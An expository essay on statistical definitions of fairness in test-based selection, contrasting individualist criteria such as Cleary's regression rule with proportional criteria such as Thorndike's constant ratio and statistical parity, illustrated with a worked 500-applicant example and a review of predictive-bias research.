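# Why statistics alone cannot choose between individualist and proportional standards of fair selection

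## Selection by test score and the dispute over fairness

In the study of testing, a fairness criterion is a rule that states when a college or employer that selects applicants by score treats the groups they come from fairly. These are usually racial or ethnic groups, and sometimes men and women. Most criteria require some rate to be equal in every group. American psychologists and statisticians proposed most of the standard criteria between 1966 and 1976, with tests in mind. Since about 2011, researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn to predict from past data, have taken up the same questions and in several cases arrived at identical mathematics, as Hutchinson and Mitchell show in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019). The criteria conflict, so a college that follows one will often admit different people than it would under another, even with the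 same applicants and the same test.

### How selection by score works

Selection starts with more applicants than places. The institution has a score for each applicant and wants to know something it cannot yet see, namely how well that person would do. The later result that the score serves to predict is the outcome measure. For a college it may be first-year grades, for an employer a supervisor's rating of performance on the job. (Test specialists call it "the criterion", which invites confusion with criteria of fairness.)

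Anyone who reaches the pass mark on the outcome measure counts as a success. The institution selects applicants whose scores are above a cutoff. It can set one cutoff for everybody or a separate one for each group, and much of the dispute is about which it should do.

A pass mark is a simplification because it counts a student who barely passes the same as one who graduates at the top of the class, though most colleges would prefer the second. Nancy Cole concedes this in *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program from the early 1970s, but thinks a pass mark is reasonable wherever the institution itself uses one, by granting a degree or continued employment to everyone who reaches a minimum level of competence.

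With both thresholds in place, every applicant falls under one of four results:

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | a correct choice | a false positive |
| Rejected | a false negative | a correct rejection |

False positives and false negatives arise because no test predicts perfectly. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, explains this by considering all the applicants who share one score. Their later outcomes would vary around the average for that score, so some people with low scores would succeed and some with high scores would fail. Wherever the institution puts the cutoff, some of those it turns away would have outperformed some of those it takes. Scarcity adds more false negatives, because if more people could succeed than there are places, even a perfect test would leave some of them out.

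An institution rarely learns about its false negatives, since the people it rejects never earn the grades that would reveal the mistake. American law schools provide some evidence, because they have admitted many minority students whom a rule based only on numbers would have rejected. Camilli reports Linda Wightman's finding that between 72 and 88 percent of these students passed the bar examination. The schools had chosen them on other evidence, so the figure probably overstates how low scorers as a whole would have done. Even so, there is little doubt that a strict cutoff would have excluded many capable lawyers.

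A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the institution selects. Its success rate, which many writers call the base rate, is the share of its applicants who would reach the pass mark if selected. Moving the cutoff changes the selection rate but not the success rate, which depends on the applicants and the pass mark.

### A pool of 500 applicants

The criteria are easiest to compare on a single set of applicants. In Cole's Case B, which she took from Robert Thorndike, a college has 100 places and 500 applicants, 400 from a majority group and 100 from a minority.

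The test scores are on a scale where the majority's average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The minority's average is −1. Cole assumes that scores and outcomes in each group follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. On that assumption, about 84 percent of the majority score higher than the average minority applicant, though the two groups' scores overlap a great deal.

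In both groups the correlation between score and outcome is .5. A correlation of 0 would mean that the score was useless for predicting the outcome by a straight line, and a correlation of 1 that it predicted the outcome exactly, so this is a moderately good test. The best straight-line prediction of outcomes from scores is the regression line. In Case B one line fits both groups:

predicted outcome = 0.5 × score

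Outcomes here are also measured in standard deviations from the majority's average. An applicant who scores 1 has a predicted outcome of 0.5, and one who scores −1 has a predicted outcome of −0.5, regardless of group.

The success rates follow from the line and the pass mark, which is set at the majority's average outcome, 0. Half of the majority, or 200 people, would reach it. The minority's average score is −1, so its average outcome is −0.5, half a standard deviation below the pass mark. In a normal distribution, 30.85 percent of cases lie more than half a standard deviation above the average, so about 31 of the 100 minority applicants would succeed. That makes about 231 successful applicants for 100 places, so even an admissions office with perfect foresight would have to turn away about 131 people who would succeed.

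The chance of success at any given score is also the same in both groups, because the line is the same and so is the spread of outcomes around it. For four scores it comes to:

| Score | Predicted outcome | Chance of reaching the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 28% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 88% |

A correlation of .5 leaves substantial error even within a single group. If the college had 200 places for the 400 majority applicants alone, it would put the cutoff at 0 and take the upper half. About 133 of the 200 it selected would succeed and 67 would fail. Among the 200 it rejected, another 67 would have succeeded. The group's selection rate and its success rate would both be 50 percent, yet a third of the places would have gone to people who fail.

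Cole chose this pool because studies of college admissions had repeatedly found a similar pattern, in which the two groups had much the same regression line but the minority group averaged lower on both the test and later grades. She names three other common patterns, in which the lines differ in slope or height. Many critics of tests worried that the minority's line lay above the majority's, so that a shared line would underpredict minority applicants' grades. By her account, those studies very rarely found this pattern.

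The groups in the pool differ by a full standard deviation on the test but by only half of one on the outcome. If anything, the pool understates how far a score gap can exceed a performance gap. Camilli cites a review of employment data by Greg Chung-Yan and Steven Cronshaw in which white and African American applicants typically differed by one standard deviation on tests of cognitive ability, by about a third of one on measures of job performance, and by about a tenth where the performance measure was an objective test instead of a supervisor's rating.

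By design, the pool includes no explanation of why the groups' scores differ and no check on whether the outcome measure is fair. Anne Anastasi, who wrote a standard textbook on psychological testing, warned in 1961 that no score can reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects, a remark that Hutchinson and Mitchell cite from the early literature. If grades or supervisors' ratings are unfair to the minority, then 30.85 percent is the wrong success rate, and every criterion that uses it starts from a wrong number. Thorndike acknowledged this problem in 1971, when he called discussions that presuppose a perfectly relevant and unbiased outcome measure "clearly oversimplified".

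### The burst of definitions, 1966 to 1976

Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace selection by examination back more than 3,000 years to tests for government posts in China. Those tests later served as a model for the examinations Britain introduced for its Indian civil service in 1833. Fairness in such systems meant standard conditions and accurate marking. Research on whether tests are fair to groups only really began in the early 1960s, according to Geisinger in *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing*.

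The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 made the question urgent. Its Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in universities and other institutions that receive federal money. Title VII prohibits employers from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex. Neither title contained a formula for deciding when a test discriminates, and courts and agencies worked out their answers later.

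In 1964 an examiner for the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission found that the electronics company Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant who had taken its five-minute screening test. The examiner objected that the test made no allowance for inequalities in test takers' backgrounds. The Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

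Opposition to tests then became organized. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists published a petition for a moratorium on standardized tests, which it said systematically denied people economic opportunity. In 1974 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, passed a resolution against standardized testing wherever the tests had not been corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing worried that interviews and personal impressions would replace tests and might well be more biased.

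Researchers responded by proposing definitions of fair selection. Robert Guion proposed one for employment in 1966, and T. Anne Cleary one for college admissions at about the same time. Thorndike and Richard Darlington published theirs in 1971, Cole and Robert Linn followed in 1973, and the *Journal of Educational Measurement* published a whole issue on the subject in March 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell list sixteen definitions from the decade, though some restate others in different mathematics, and several authors proposed a definition only to explore it, not to recommend it.

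Over these years the definitions also shifted from the test itself to how it was used. Cleary had asked whether a test was biased, whereas Thorndike, Linn and Cole asked whether an institution was using a test fairly, including where it set its cutoffs. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, explained to readers outside the field that an institution can use a biased test fairly or an unbiased one unfairly. Judging the test alone therefore does not settle whether selection is fair. In the pool above, one regression line fits both groups and the predictions are equally accurate for each, but the college still has to decide whom to admit.

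After the 1976 issue, work on quantitative definitions of fair selection more or less stopped, though research on bias in single test questions continued and gave test makers methods they still use. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute the halt to the definitions themselves, which competed with one another while nobody could say when to prefer which. Cole, who had taken part in the work, came to a similar view. In a passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote from *The New Faces of Fairness*, Cole and Zieky (2001) judged that the work of the period "had results that were ultimately disappointing". They reported that it had produced no agreed method for telling whether a test is fair, and that the profession and the general public often meant different things by the word. Their verdict also covers a criterion that Cole herself had recommended for wide use three decades earlier.

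### Two standards

The many definitions of fairness rest on two ideas. The first is that an institution should judge each person on predicted performance. Under this standard, two applicants with the same prospects deserve the same treatment, whatever group they come from, and if one group ends up with few places, that is not by itself a sign of unfairness. In the pool, an applicant with a score of 1 has a 72 percent chance of success in either group, so this standard treats any two applicants with that score alike.

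The second idea is that an institution should give each group its fair share. That share could be based on the group's proportion of all applicants or of those who would succeed. In this pool, the minority makes up 20 percent of applicants but only about 13 percent of those who would succeed. Much of this standard's appeal comes from the test's errors. Camilli points out that when a test is imperfect and one group scores lower, that group has a higher rate of false negatives, even though the institution treats equal scores alike.

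Thorndike wrote in 1971 that the two ideas "will always be in conflict". "Always" is slightly too strong, since a test that predicted perfectly would remove the conflict between the definitions he was comparing, but no real test predicts nearly that well. American civil rights policy contains the same tension. A committee of the National Research Council, whose 1989 report Camilli quotes, called it a "persistent anomaly" that the law protects the rights of individuals while regulators detect discrimination by looking at effects on groups.

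In the 1970s, Thorndike, Linn, and the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued that every fairness criterion contains a judgment about social values, whether or not its author states it. If they were right, an institution cannot determine which criterion to adopt from scores and outcomes alone.

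## Criteria that rank people by predicted performance

The regression criterion is one of the first statistical rules for judging applicants by their prospects. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for members of a group if its predictions of their outcomes are consistently too high or too low. Every test makes errors about individuals, but a test can still meet the criterion if those errors cancel out within each group. A test fails if, for example, one group's real grades are higher on average than the test predicted.

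### The regression criterion

To apply the rule, a researcher needs both scores and later outcomes for people in each group. She fits a regression line to each group and checks whether the lines coincide. A single equation can do both jobs:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group)

Here "group" equals 1 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else. The number b₂ is the gap between the two lines at a score of 0, and b₃ is the difference between their slopes. If both are zero, one line fits both groups. Otherwise the college must use each group's own line. Either way, it ranks all applicants by predicted outcome and fills its places from the top.

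The regression criterion therefore sometimes requires different cutoffs. In Cole's Case A, the test scores are the same as in the pool of 500 applicants, but the minority does as well as the majority on the outcome measure. The majority's regression line is still 0.5 × score, and the minority's is parallel to it, half a standard deviation higher. A college that used the majority's line for everyone would underpredict minority applicants' outcomes by that amount and select only about 4 of the 100. With separate lines, it selects minority applicants who score above −.158 and majority applicants who score above .842. Both cutoffs correspond to a predicted outcome of 0.42, and the college takes 20 percent of each group.

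In the original pool, Case B, one regression line fits both groups, so the applicants with the highest scores also have the highest predictions. A common cutoff of .71 fills the 100 places with roughly 96 majority applicants (23.9 percent of that group) and 4 minority applicants (about 4.5 percent). The test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, and a college that selects this way fully satisfies the regression criterion.

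### Equal chances of success

Under Guion's definition for employment, unfair discrimination exists when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it. He considered illegal discrimination largely an ethical question, but added, in a line Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, that "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence".

Read literally, Guion's definition is weak. An employer who hired by lottery would satisfy it, because every applicant would have the same chance of a job. Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned it into a usable selection rule in 1971. The employer decides on the lowest chance of success it will accept, say 70 percent, and hires people from every group down to that level. To find the chance for a given applicant, it computes

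Z = (pass mark − predicted outcome) / standard error

and looks up the share of a normal distribution that lies above Z. The standard error measures how widely real outcomes scatter around the predictions. It equals the standard deviation of outcomes in the group multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between score and outcome. A chance of 70 percent corresponds to a predicted outcome about half a standard error above the pass mark.

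An employer with a fixed number of openings cannot also fix the risk in advance, so Cole lets the acceptable risk vary until the places are full and requires only that it be the same in both groups. Everyone in the pool has the same standard error, √(1 − .25), or .866, so the equal-risk rule picks the same 100 people as the regression criterion. The least promising of them has a score of .71 and a predicted outcome of .355, which gives a Z of −.41. Since 66 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point, that person has a 66 percent chance of success.

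The regression criterion and the equal-risk rule differ when predictions are more accurate for one group than for another. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted outcome of 0.5, and the pass mark is 0. If the standard error is .866 in the first applicant's group and .6 in the second's, their chances of success are 72 and 80 percent. The regression criterion treats them alike, while the equal-risk rule prefers the second. Cole's conclusion that the equal-risk rule works against groups whose outcomes are hard to predict holds only when the predicted outcome is above the pass mark. If the pass mark were 1, the applicants' chances would be 28 and 20 percent, and the equal-risk rule would prefer the first, whose prediction is less certain.

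Both rules also depend on what the institution knows. Employers can observe whether people succeed, but they need a statistical model to estimate anyone's probability of success. Two applicants who each have a 72 percent chance based on a test score may have different chances once the college adds their high school grades. "Equal prospects" therefore means equal prospects given the information used, and someone has to decide which information to collect.

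### Predictive parity

A third rule, predictive parity, requires that the same share of the people selected from each group succeed. Linn described it in *Fair Test Use in Selection* (1973) as one possible criterion but did not recommend it. He credited it to Guion and to Einhorn and Bass, but Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick later pointed out that this was apparently a mistake.

Einhorn and Bass equalize the chance of success for the last person admitted from each group, while predictive parity equalizes the average chance over everyone admitted. The two rules are easy to confuse because both concern the chance of success among people who get in. In the pool, the common cutoff of .71 does not quite achieve predictive parity, since about 76 percent of the selected majority applicants would succeed, compared with about 74 percent of the selected minority applicants. The minority's figure is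 lower because fewer of its members have very high scores, so more of those selected are close to the cutoff.

To make the averages equal, the college would have to raise the minority's cutoff to about .88 and lower the majority's to about .70. The minority would then get about 3 places instead of 4. The college would admit a majority applicant with a score of .80 but reject a minority applicant with the same score, though both have the same chance of success. Few people who care about equal treatment would want that result. It is a good reason for caution in interpreting a gap in success rates among those selected, since such a gap can appear even when an institution has held everyone to the same standard.

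### Whose interests the rules serve

In the pool, about 76 of the 100 people selected at the common cutoff would succeed, compared with about 46 if the college drew names at random. No other way of using the scores does better, because replacing any selected applicant with a rejected one would bring in someone with a lower predicted outcome and so reduce the expected performance of the class. An institution that spends heavily on each student or trainee has a reason to want the highest expected performance.

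The regression criterion and the equal-risk rule protect the claim to equal treatment for equal predictions, which many people regard as basic to fairness. A majority or minority applicant with a score of .75 benefits from a rule that prevents her from being passed over for someone with weaker prospects. Cole thinks the two rules serve only performance and sacrifice fairness to the applicant, which seems too strong. Hunter and Schmidt later divided people who accept the claim to equal treatment by whether they would allow group membership itself as a predictor, as the separate lines in Case A require.

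Cole is right, though, that the protection covers only predictions. Neither rule gives weight to how false negatives fall across groups, or to anything an institution might value beyond the outcome measure, such as a police force that resembles the city it serves. A college that adopts the regression criterion has decided that these things should not affect who gets in, and it could not have derived that decision from the regression lines.

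### When scores predict poorly

The rules are harder to defend when a test predicts poorly for one group. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same average score and outcome, and half of each would succeed. The correlation between score and outcome is .5 in the first group and .25 in the second. If the college selects everyone whose predicted outcome is more than 0.4 standard deviations above average, members of the first group need a score 0.8 standard deviations above average, and members of the second need 1.6. About 21 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second get in. The groups are equally able, but the test predicts the second group's outcomes less accurately, so few of its members can show that they are likely to do well.

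Cole observes that a lower cutoff might instead seem intuitive where there is more uncertainty. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue in *Differential validity in fair lending* that less accurate prediction for some groups is a harm in itself, which enforcement of American fair-lending law does not adequately recognize. They expect the gap to matter more as lenders turn to advanced statistical methods.

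A test that predicts poorly can also pass Cleary's check even when the groups' average scores are far apart. When one regression line fits both groups, and scores and outcomes have the same spread within each, the gap in average outcomes equals the correlation times the gap in average scores. In the pool, a correlation of 0.5 and a score gap of one standard deviation give an outcome gap of half a standard deviation. A test with a correlation of 0.25 could show a score gap of two standard deviations for the same difference in outcomes and still count as unbiased. Hutchinson and Mitchell draw from a graph in Darlington's 1971 paper the general point that, under Cleary's rule, the worse a test predicts the outcome, the more closely its scores may track group membership.

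In Case D, the starkest of Cole's examples, the majority's regression line is steeper than the minority's and lies above it over the range that matters. Because the lines differ, a college following the regression criterion uses both, and it selects none of the 100 minority applicants, although about 16 of them (15.9 percent) could succeed. The criterion Cole recommends, which gives people who would succeed the same chance of selection in every group, would select 17. Better prediction for the minority does not necessarily solve the problem. In Case E, the minority's line is the steeper of the two, and the regression criterion still selects only 2 of the 100.

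A defender of the regression criterion can reply that the college does not know which 16 people in Case D would succeed. Even the most promising minority applicant has a lower predicted outcome than the lowest-ranked majority applicant it admits, so admitting any minority applicant would mean rejecting someone with better prospects on the evidence it has. Cole answers that the institution is responsible for that evidence, and that rejected applicants would be right to blame the college for not finding a better test.

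The two sides agree about the statistics but disagree about who should bear the burden of a test that predicts poorly. Under the regression criterion, the burden falls on capable members of the group whose performance is poorly predicted. Under Cole's alternative, the institution accepts some weaker prospects, but some majority applicants also lose their places, even though they did not choose the test either.

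### Whether tests predict equally well

How often such cases arise is an empirical question, and Cleary was among the first to study it. Earlier research had found that the SAT, the main American college admissions test, predicted grades about as well at black colleges as at white ones. But Kenneth Clark and Lawrence Plotkin suggested in 1963 that the test might not be a valid predictor for black students at integrated colleges.

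Cleary compared black and white students within each of three integrated colleges, two in the east and one in the southwest. She had trouble finding colleges with enough black students to analyze, and most had no record of race. At the first of the three, a state-supported school with about 5,000 male students, two people independently judged race from identification photographs, and a third settled disagreements. Cleary checked the result against a list from the NAACP. She then compared all the black students with two samples of white students, one random and one matched to the black students by curriculum and year. The matching guarded against grade differences that arose only because the groups took different courses. She also included high school class rank where she could, since colleges generally used it alongside the SAT.

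At the two eastern colleges she found no significant difference between the regression lines. At the southwestern college she did find one, but the common line predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, the opposite of what critics of the test feared. She described the SAT there as slightly biased in their favor. She also warned that three colleges could not represent the range of American higher education, and she drew no general conclusion.

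Later and much larger studies mostly had similar results. In *Test Bias* (1971), a follow-up at 13 institutions, Temp looked especially for signs that equations based on white students would underpredict black students' grades. The study was among those that led Cole to call such underprediction very rare. In 2013 Krista Mattern and Brian Patterson of the College Board, which owns the SAT, published an analysis of students who had entered 177 institutions between 2006 and 2008, and again found that the usual predictions were too high for black students.

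By 2010 most specialists considered it settled that the lines rarely differed in slope, and that when they differed in height, the test overpredicted the minority group's performance. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, then challenged both claims. They argued that most studies had been far too small to detect a difference in slopes. Across 406 studies of employment tests published between 1954 and 1969, the median sample was 68 people. Even a study with 17,020 white and 1,212 black workers had, by their calculation, only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a real difference in slopes, when researchers usually aim for 80 percent. In a second analysis from the same study, the chance was about 5 percent. That figure is less damaging than it looks, because it was calculated for a difference as tiny as the one in the data, where the correlations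 were .15 and .14, and failing to detect so small a difference matters little.

Their second argument was that apparent overprediction could be an artifact. Using computer simulations with billions of samples, they showed that standard methods often find a lower line for the minority where none exists in the underlying relationship. Unreliable scores are one cause, and the algebra is simple. Suppose that outcomes depend on true ability in the same way in both groups, with a slope of 0.5, but that a fifth of the variation in test scores is random error. The error flattens the observed slope to 0.4. It also pulls each group's line toward that group's own average, and the gap between the lines comes to

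0.5 × (1 − 0.8) × (difference in average ability)

When the groups differ by one standard deviation, the lower-scoring group's regression line sits 0.1 below the other, even though ability affects performance equally in both groups. A gap between the lines therefore need not reflect any difference in how ability turns into performance. But a college has only the error-prone scores to work with, so it would still predict slightly too high for the lower-scoring group.

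Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, took up these objections and concluded that tests of cognitive ability still overpredict African Americans' job performance. The evidence for Hispanic workers is less consistent. In 2020 Christopher Berry and colleagues estimated that tests underpredicted their performance by .21 standard deviations on average. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2021), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, used 119 studies that each contained all the necessary figures and found overprediction of between .04 and .20. Researchers usually have performance data only for people who were hired, whose scores vary less than those of applicants, and much of the difference between the two estimates comes from how they correct for this. Because the correction can change the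 sign of the result, an employer should be slow to call its test either biased or unbiased for Hispanic workers.

Dahlke and Sackett (2021), in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*, found that the familiar patterns by race also hold when colleges combine several predictors in admissions, as most do. The College Board funded the research and supplied the data. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, interpreted data from the same source differently. They compared three models: one regression line for both groups, parallel lines, and lines that differ in both height and slope. The third model fit best in all 247 college cohorts with black and white students and in all 264 with Latino and white students.

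Such a uniform result is surprising, since the average cohort in the first comparison had only about 120 black students, and Aguinis himself had stressed that such differences are hard to detect in small groups. Even if the result is right, a better fit shows that the lines differ, but not how large the difference is or which group it hurts. More recently, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025, *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy Plus Colleges*) found no underprediction for students from less advantaged backgrounds at several of the most selective American colleges.

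The evidence gives little support to the fear that admissions tests routinely underpredict black students' grades. It also supports, with somewhat less certainty, the claim that one regression line fits everyone. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* reports one exception, among 972 workers at a garment manufacturer whose performance was measured objectively. Ability test scores predicted performance better for black workers than for white workers, and a common cutoff would have underpredicted black applicants' performance.

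Overprediction also does not explain why a group's outcomes fall below the predictions. Aguinis and Culpepper note that college grades depend on things the test does not measure, including the academic advice students receive and whether their parents went to college. If a college advises its black students badly, their grades will be lower than their test scores predict, and their regression line will be lower too. A college that strictly followed the regression criterion would then use that lower line for the next year's applicants and admit fewer black students because it had advised the previous ones badly.

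## Criteria that give groups proportional shares

Ranking everyone by predicted outcome gives the minority in the pool of 500 about 4 of the 100 places, far below its share of the applicants or of those who would succeed. Many people find that gap unfair however accurate the predictions are, and several fairness criteria are meant to close it. They fix each group's share of places, and the college sets separate cutoffs to produce those shares. Cole calls such a rule a quota model. Someone chooses the shares in advance by judging what is fair, for example that half the people a firm hires should be women, or that its staff should match the local population. Hunter and Schmidt later named the ethical view behind these rules the quota position.

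### Proportional to what

A "proportional share" means nothing definite until someone chooses a benchmark, the set of people whose makeup the selected class should match:

group's places = total places × (group's members in the benchmark / everyone in the benchmark)

The benchmark could be the population the college serves, the people who apply, or the applicants who would succeed. Suppose that the minority makes up 30 percent of the population of the college's state. If the college takes the highest scorers within each group, the three benchmarks give the following results, with the common cutoff of the regression criterion for comparison:

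| Basis for the places | Minority places | Majority places | Minority cutoff | Majority cutoff | Selected minority applicants who would succeed | Successes in the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | 4 | 96 | .71 | .71 | 74% | 76 |
| Share of those who would succeed | 13 | 87 | .11 | .78 | 63% | 76 |
| Share of applicants | 20 | 80 | −.16 | .84 | 59% | 74 |
| Share of population | 30 | 70 | −.48 | .93 | 53% | 72 |

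Three rules that can all rightly be called proportional give the minority from 13 to 30 places. That range is wider than the gap between ranking by prediction and the proportional rule that gives the minority the fewest places.

Each benchmark has a weakness. A population figure includes people who never wanted to apply. A count of applicants leaves out people who did not apply because they expected to be rejected, so an employer with a bad enough reputation could easily meet its target. The number of people who would succeed depends on how success is measured, and the college's estimate has to include people it has never admitted.

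In 1972 the US government issued an order that covered universities as federal contractors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* recounts that the order added women to the groups whose "underutilization" required a contractor to set goals and timetables. Women were earning doctorates in substantial and growing numbers. Professors argued furiously about whether the order demanded proportional representation, but the answer mattered much less if women's share of faculty jobs was compared with their share of doctorate holders rather than their share of the population.

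Existing workforces are another possible benchmark, and data on their makeup are easy to find. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on the mix of people that AI systems should depict, argues that such data cannot by themselves justify a demographic target. An occupation's makeup has many causes, and the data do not show which of them are morally arbitrary. The paper does not rule out using the data, but it places the burden of proof on whoever does. The same burden seems to fall on anyone who proposes a benchmark for a college.

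### Equal selection rates

If the benchmark is the applicants, each group's share of places equals its share of applications, which is the same as requiring equal selection rates:

selected minority applicants / all minority applicants = selected majority applicants / all majority applicants

In the pool, both sides equal 20 percent, so the minority gets 20 places and the majority 80. In 1971 Darlington listed a version of this rule that requires zero correlation between test score and group. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote him calling it "starkly simple". The rule later became more prominent in machine learning, where it is called demographic parity or statistical parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that statistical parity is equivalent to a measure of population representativity that some legal frameworks recommend. The four-fifths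 rule in American employment guidelines is a looser version of statistical parity.

Equal selection rates move about 16 places from the majority to the minority, compared with the common cutoff. The majority applicants who lose places have scores between .71 and .84 and an average chance of success of about 67 percent. The minority applicants who gain places have scores between −.16 and .71 and an average chance of about 55 percent. The exchange reduces the number of successes by roughly two in a class of 100.

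The difference is larger for individuals. The college now rejects a majority applicant with a score of .80, who has a 68 percent chance of success, and admits a minority applicant with a score of −.10, who has a 48 percent chance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that an equivalent conflict arises in insurance. If everyone pays a premium equal to their own risk, and one group has a lower average risk, the groups' average premiums must differ. An insurer can avoid this difference by charging everyone the same premium. Similarly, the college could hold a lottery among all 500 applicants, which would give every person and every group the same chance but make no use of the test. To get equal rates while still using the test, the college has to treat some applicants with the same score differently.

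### Thorndike's constant ratio criterion

Thorndike proposed a rule in 1971 that uses success rates to set the shares. In his words, which Cole quotes, a college should set its cutoffs so that applicants qualify "in proportion to the fraction of the two groups reaching a specified level" of performance. As a formula:

minority selection rate / majority selection rate = minority success rate / majority success rate

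The success rates in the pool are 30.85 and 50 percent, and their ratio is .617. The minority's selection rate must therefore be .617 times the majority's. To fill 100 places,

400 × s + 100 × (.617 × s) = 100

where s is the majority's selection rate. The solution is about 21.7 percent, which makes the minority's rate 13.4 percent. The college takes about 87 majority applicants and 13 minority applicants.

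At first sight this rule has little to do with quotas, since the groups' selection rates differ. But about 31 of the 231 people who would succeed belong to the minority, and 31 is 13.4 percent of 231. The match is exact, and it holds in any pool. If selection rates are proportional to success rates, then each group's selection rate is its success rate times some constant k. Multiplying by the number of applicants gives

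group's places = k × number in the group who would succeed

with the same k for every group. Thorndike's rule is therefore a proportional share of a smaller pool, the applicants who would succeed. Here k is .433, so each group gets about 43 places for every 100 of its members who would succeed. At the common cutoff, by contrast, the majority gets 48 places for every 100 and the minority only 14.

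Thorndike rejected the regression criterion as a test of fairness because of that disparity. Cleary would call the test in the pool unbiased, yet using it gives the minority about a third of the places that its successes would warrant. Thorndike concluded that the question centered on "fair use of the test scores, rather than on the scores themselves", and that a college could select fairly by using different cutoffs and regression lines for different groups.

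Benjamin Eva's recent criterion of "base rate tracking", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, requires the average predicted risk in each group to mirror how often the predicted event happens there. Unlike Thorndike's criterion, which applies to the college's selections, it applies to the predictions themselves. *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart 2024) compares the ideals behind base rate tracking and a variant that, like Thorndike's criterion, uses ratios. The predictions in the pool already satisfy base rate tracking. The average predicted chance of success is 50 percent for majority applicants and 31 percent for minority applicants, which are the true success rates. The disproportion appears only when the college sets a cutoff at .71, because far fewer minority applicants are above it.

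Thorndike's constant ratio criterion also removes the penalty for poor prediction. In the earlier example of two equally able groups, one of which the test predicted less well, it would select the same percentage of both. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a 1979 report on choosing trainee air traffic controllers, suggests that an employer that selects fewer people from one group can use the criterion to check whether a lower success rate accounts for the difference. If it does, few people are likely to regard the procedure as unfair.

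The report's simulations also show why small samples call for caution. When the minority and majority samples came from the same population, and selection and success rates were equal, the ratio should have been 1. In minority samples of 100 people, it ranged from .89 to 1.11 by chance alone.

### Distrust of the outcome measure

If the success rates used in Thorndike's rule are biased, the shares it assigns will be biased too. Suppose that instructors grade minority students a quarter of a standard deviation too low. Without that bias, about 40 of the 100 minority applicants would reach the pass mark instead of 31, and the group's share would rise from 13 places to 17. If biased grading explained the entire gap in outcomes, half of each group would succeed and the minority would get 20 places. Thorndike's rule thus produces equal selection rates if we assume that the groups would succeed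 equally often.

Distrust of the outcome record is one of the main arguments for equal selection rates. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes them as suitable where flawed or biased measurement makes that record untrustworthy, because a college can calculate them without using outcomes. But distrust alone does not justify admitting 20 minority applicants. A college that suspects its grades are biased, but thinks the bias explains half the gap, has a reason to admit about 17.

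A rule that needs no data on outcomes also places no limit on whom the college chooses within each group. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls this the "laziness" of the criterion, since an employer can choose men carefully and women at random and still have equal selection rates. If the college chose its 80 majority students from the pool by score and its 20 minority students at random, about 78 percent of the majority students and 31 percent of the minority students would succeed. The rule would even allow it to admit the 20 minority applicants with the lowest scores, of whom about 2 would succeed.

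Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe the danger of such a policy in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). An institution could admit unqualified members of a group now and later cite their failures to justify discriminating against the group. In an innocent version, an employer looks for talent among people who studied economics because it doesn't know that the most talented members of one group tend to study something else. The employer selects the right number of people from that group but misses many of its most talented members. Thorndike's rule is open to the same objection, because a lottery within each group would satisfy it too.

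These examples prove that proportional shares are not enough to make selection fair. They are much weaker evidence that the shares are unimportant, because a college can also be required to choose the most promising applicants in each group, as every row of the table above assumes. Biased grades do not necessarily prevent this, since the order within a group stays the same if instructors grade all minority students too low by the same amount. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reviews the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and a later paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, and judges the case against statistical parity to be "rather weak". He argues that statistical parity plays a distinctive role in fairness and should be balanced with other considerations.

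### Injustice behind the scores

A second argument applies even when the grades are accurate. The minority in the pool may be less well prepared because its members went to worse schools, and a college that selects on preparation passes that disadvantage on. *Ação afirmativa* (2022), a philosophy entry from the University of Lisbon, distinguishes backward-looking arguments for preferential treatment, based on compensation for past harms, from forward-looking arguments, based on its effects. Thorndike's rule compensates poorly, because if bad schools reduce a group's success rate, the rule reduces its share of places too. Compensation is a reason to use the group's share of the applicants or of the population as the benchmark instead.

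In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) build on a framework in which Sorelle Friedler and colleagues recommend equal selection rates when groups have equal abilities but biased measurement makes them look unequal. Hertweck and colleagues add a stage before measurement, in which people's lives turn the potential they were born with into abilities. They call the unequal effect of circumstances at this stage "life's bias".

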